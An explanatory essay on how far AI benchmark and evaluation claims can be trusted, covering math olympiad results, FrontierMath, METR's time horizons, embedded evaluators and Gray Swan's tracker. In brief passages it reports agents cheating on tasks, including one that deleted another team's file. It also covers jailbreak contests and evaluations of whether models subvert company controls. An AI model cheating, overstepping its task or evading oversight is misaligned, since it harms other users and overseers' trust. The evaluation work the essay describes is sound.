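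In some ways XBOW's ranking is stronger evidence than a capture-the-flag result, because the software was real and the companies judging the reports had good reason to reject worthless ones. But the points reward volume. A funded company with an automated system can examine far more software than a person working alone, so XBOW could have come first even if the best humans were better at finding flaws in any given program. The ranking also doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed. Everyone in Palisade's contests had the same puzzles and deadline, so those contests compare skill more fairly, although puzzles are less realistic than companies' software.

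### Two gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems. Both models scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for a gold medal.

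OpenAI chose its own graders, three former Olympiad medallists who marked each proof independently and agreed on the score. Google DeepMind arranged for the Olympiad's official coordinators to mark its model's work by the same standards as the students'. Official grading is better evidence, because a company that chooses its graders might choose lenient ones. The difference mattered less here because OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

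The argument was mainly about timing. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. According to several reports, the organisers had asked AI companies to wait a week after the ceremony so that the students would get the attention. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the organiser OpenAI contacted had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, which it did. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, pointedly said that his company had respected the organisers' original request. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI was not part of the official grading arrangement and may never have received the longer request. But announcing first did give OpenAI two days as the only company with a publicly known gold-medal score.

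Neither way of grading the proofs could show how the models had produced them. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score, but the organisers said they could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. The public could not use either model at the time. When the research project MathArena gave the same problems to publicly available models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

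Programming contests raise similar problems. In *FAIR*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that some AI scores count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Human contestants can usually try again too, but many contests penalize each wrong submission, which discourages guessing. A company can therefore truthfully report that a model solved a contest's problems even if the model didn't follow the contest's rules.

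### Who paid for FrontierMath

Independent organisations have their own conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, for example, kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the organisation should have been more open.

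In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had misused its access, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power and a different selection of problems. The secrecy damaged trust, but the funding apparently did not stop Epoch from publishing a result that embarrassed its sponsor.

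### METR's time-horizon chart

Caveats can also get lost after a careful organisation publishes its work. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, released a widely shared chart of models' time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

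METR's chart showed the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, which is too low a success rate to trust a model with a job. Many people nevertheless took it to show how long an AI could work by itself, or how long a job it could be trusted with. In METR's first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The estimates were also uncertain, and became more so as models improved. In late 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The tasks were mostly in software, so the chart is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

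METR had stated these limits, but MIT Technology Review still called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Specialists misread it too. Petrov and Volkov applied METR's method to the Cyber Apocalypse results and found a 50% time horizon of about an hour, but wrote in their summary that AI agents "can reliably solve" challenges of that length.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let "embedded" outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. Evaluators would no longer be limited to the finished model, but a company that opens its records will also want some control over what they publish.

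Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working with such access. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It also argued that evaluators could draw conclusions from evidence the company could not publish, such as details of its training and computing power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported the first results of this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, and METR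 was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and how much its findings depended on it. But METR said that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and outside researchers can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its announcement of the pilot.

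OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more restrictive than an employee's would be. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

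NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it did not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September, but welcomed the programme and thought the four organisations were good choices. Both judgements seem right. Six people with access to training records can learn things that no public contest could reveal. But the rule on staff conversations could keep an important warning out of a report if OpenAI will not confirm it and no document supports it.

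*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit as soon as they became public. It is harder to justify when evaluators find that a company's own safety tests are poor, because publishing that would not help an attacker in the same way, and customers might want to know before the tests are improved.

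Funding also complicates third-party evaluation. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, a major competitor of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the donations have affected its findings, but readers can take them into account only because Transluce publishes the figures.

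### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, combines public contests with private tests. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public website with results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps the benchmark questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and publishes every result. It also runs public contests where people try to make anonymous models break their safety rules. Gray Swan has paid participants more than $1 million and uses the attacks they discover in its tests. Like Palisade, it uses a crowd to find weaknesses that its own staff might miss.

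The tracker also has features of a spectacle. Gray Swan offers journalists press kits with charts and logos, and its most dramatic result spread quickly. The cheating benchmark puts AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could take a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Two days after the launch, InternetUA (2026) published an article in Ukrainian under almost the same headline, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

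| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The headline is certainly right about the two models at the bottom, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon is much less reliable. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but the final figure averages 25 scenarios, so each scenario contributes up to four percentage points. One scenario in which Gemini always cheated and Claude never did would account for the whole gap. A different set of scenarios could therefore change the order of the leading models, no matter how many times Gray Swan repeated the existing ones.

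Contest figures can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. In a challenge that ended on 27 November, the most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. With the same chance each time, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^100).

Government evaluators word such results more cautiously. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and calls the figures lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. NIST says its cheating figures show what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". These descriptions are more accurate than a ranking of the most honest AI, but less likely to get news coverage.

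Gray Swan is less independent than a government institute. It sells AI security products and services, so it gains when companies worry about the hazards it measures. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test. The gap of more than 40 percentage points between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by subtle favouritism, but Kolter's board seat is a good reason for someone else to repeat the comparison among the highest-ranked models.

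### A simulation of scores as competitive signals

Even a well-designed benchmark can change the systems it measures once investors and customers pay attention to the scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) study this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market with six AI companies, four types of funder, a regulator, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Simple rules control the companies, regulator and funders in some runs, and language models control them in others. Each run lasts 40 simulated months.

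Each company has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these, and each group of customers cares about them in different proportions. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark

A positive gap means the benchmark overstates what customers get. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Companies gradually learn what raises their scores and invest in it, and the higher scores attract more funding.

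The main experiment replaced public benchmarks with secret ones, which evaluators often recommend to prevent gaming. When language models controlled the companies, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 benchmarks but grew on the other three. It grew because the secret version of a test may measure a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a medical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, and a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. Its total is about 0.61. If the secret questions weight the two equally, the total rises to 0.65, although the model's abilities are unchanged.

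This result depends heavily on how far Dave and colleagues chose to make the secret weights differ from the public ones. When they kept the weights the same, the pattern disappeared. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it suggests that an evaluator who makes a test secret should check that it still measures the same thing.

A smaller experiment simulated conditions like those in the dispute over Chatbot Arena. The evaluator became a business, companies paid to submit up to ten versions of a model, and only the best score counted. Paying companies also got early information about new benchmarks. The average gap grew by 0.011 and 0.008 in the two runs controlled by language models. Two runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the experiment also removed a delay in reporting scores, which made scores easier to inflate. Market concentration fell in these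 runs but rose in 30 rule-based ones, so it is unclear from the simulation whether paid testing helps the largest companies.

### Proposed remedies

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests like supervised school exams. Every model would face secret questions in the same sealed environment, and the organisers would replace some of the questions each round and publish the old ones for checking. This would make it much harder to train on the answers or enter a specially tuned model, but it would be expensive because somebody has to keep writing good questions. Wohnig and colleagues recognise that secret tests give great power to whoever runs them, and propose sharing control among many reviewers whose influence depends on their record. This approach might work for questions with clear answers, but it would do little for a test like Andon's shop,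 where the surprises come from customers and staff.

Other proposals aim to make the evaluators more trustworthy. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It would allow redactions only for a few purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and limit how long the redaction process can take. It also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation and continuing their funding after an unflattering report. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was broader, although its stated reason would probably qualify as protecting intellectual property.

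The Forum also has a detailed independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the company under review. Stricter rules could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation know that a harsh report may keep them from being invited back. A code of conduct for evaluators can't remove that pressure, but a legal right of access could.

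Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. If Cotra is right, redactions do more harm here than in a financial audit, because other researchers need the evidence to work out which methods are sound.

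Official-sounding language can hide this uncertainty. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that companies use the same evaluations to market their products and to influence government regulation. They object to treating evaluations as technical standards, because the word "standard" suggests that experts in the subject have reached a consensus. A company's own safety score may lack that consensus.

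Petrov and Volkov's proposal is much cheaper. They want funders to offer prizes for getting the best performance out of AI systems in existing hacking competitions, hundreds of which are held each year. An independent evaluator could check its own elicitation against these results, much as CAI's 20 solved puzzles exposed the weakness of Palisade's harness. Evaluators already draw on public tests to some extent. For example, a footnote in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 links to Andon's post on how the model ran a simulated vending machine.
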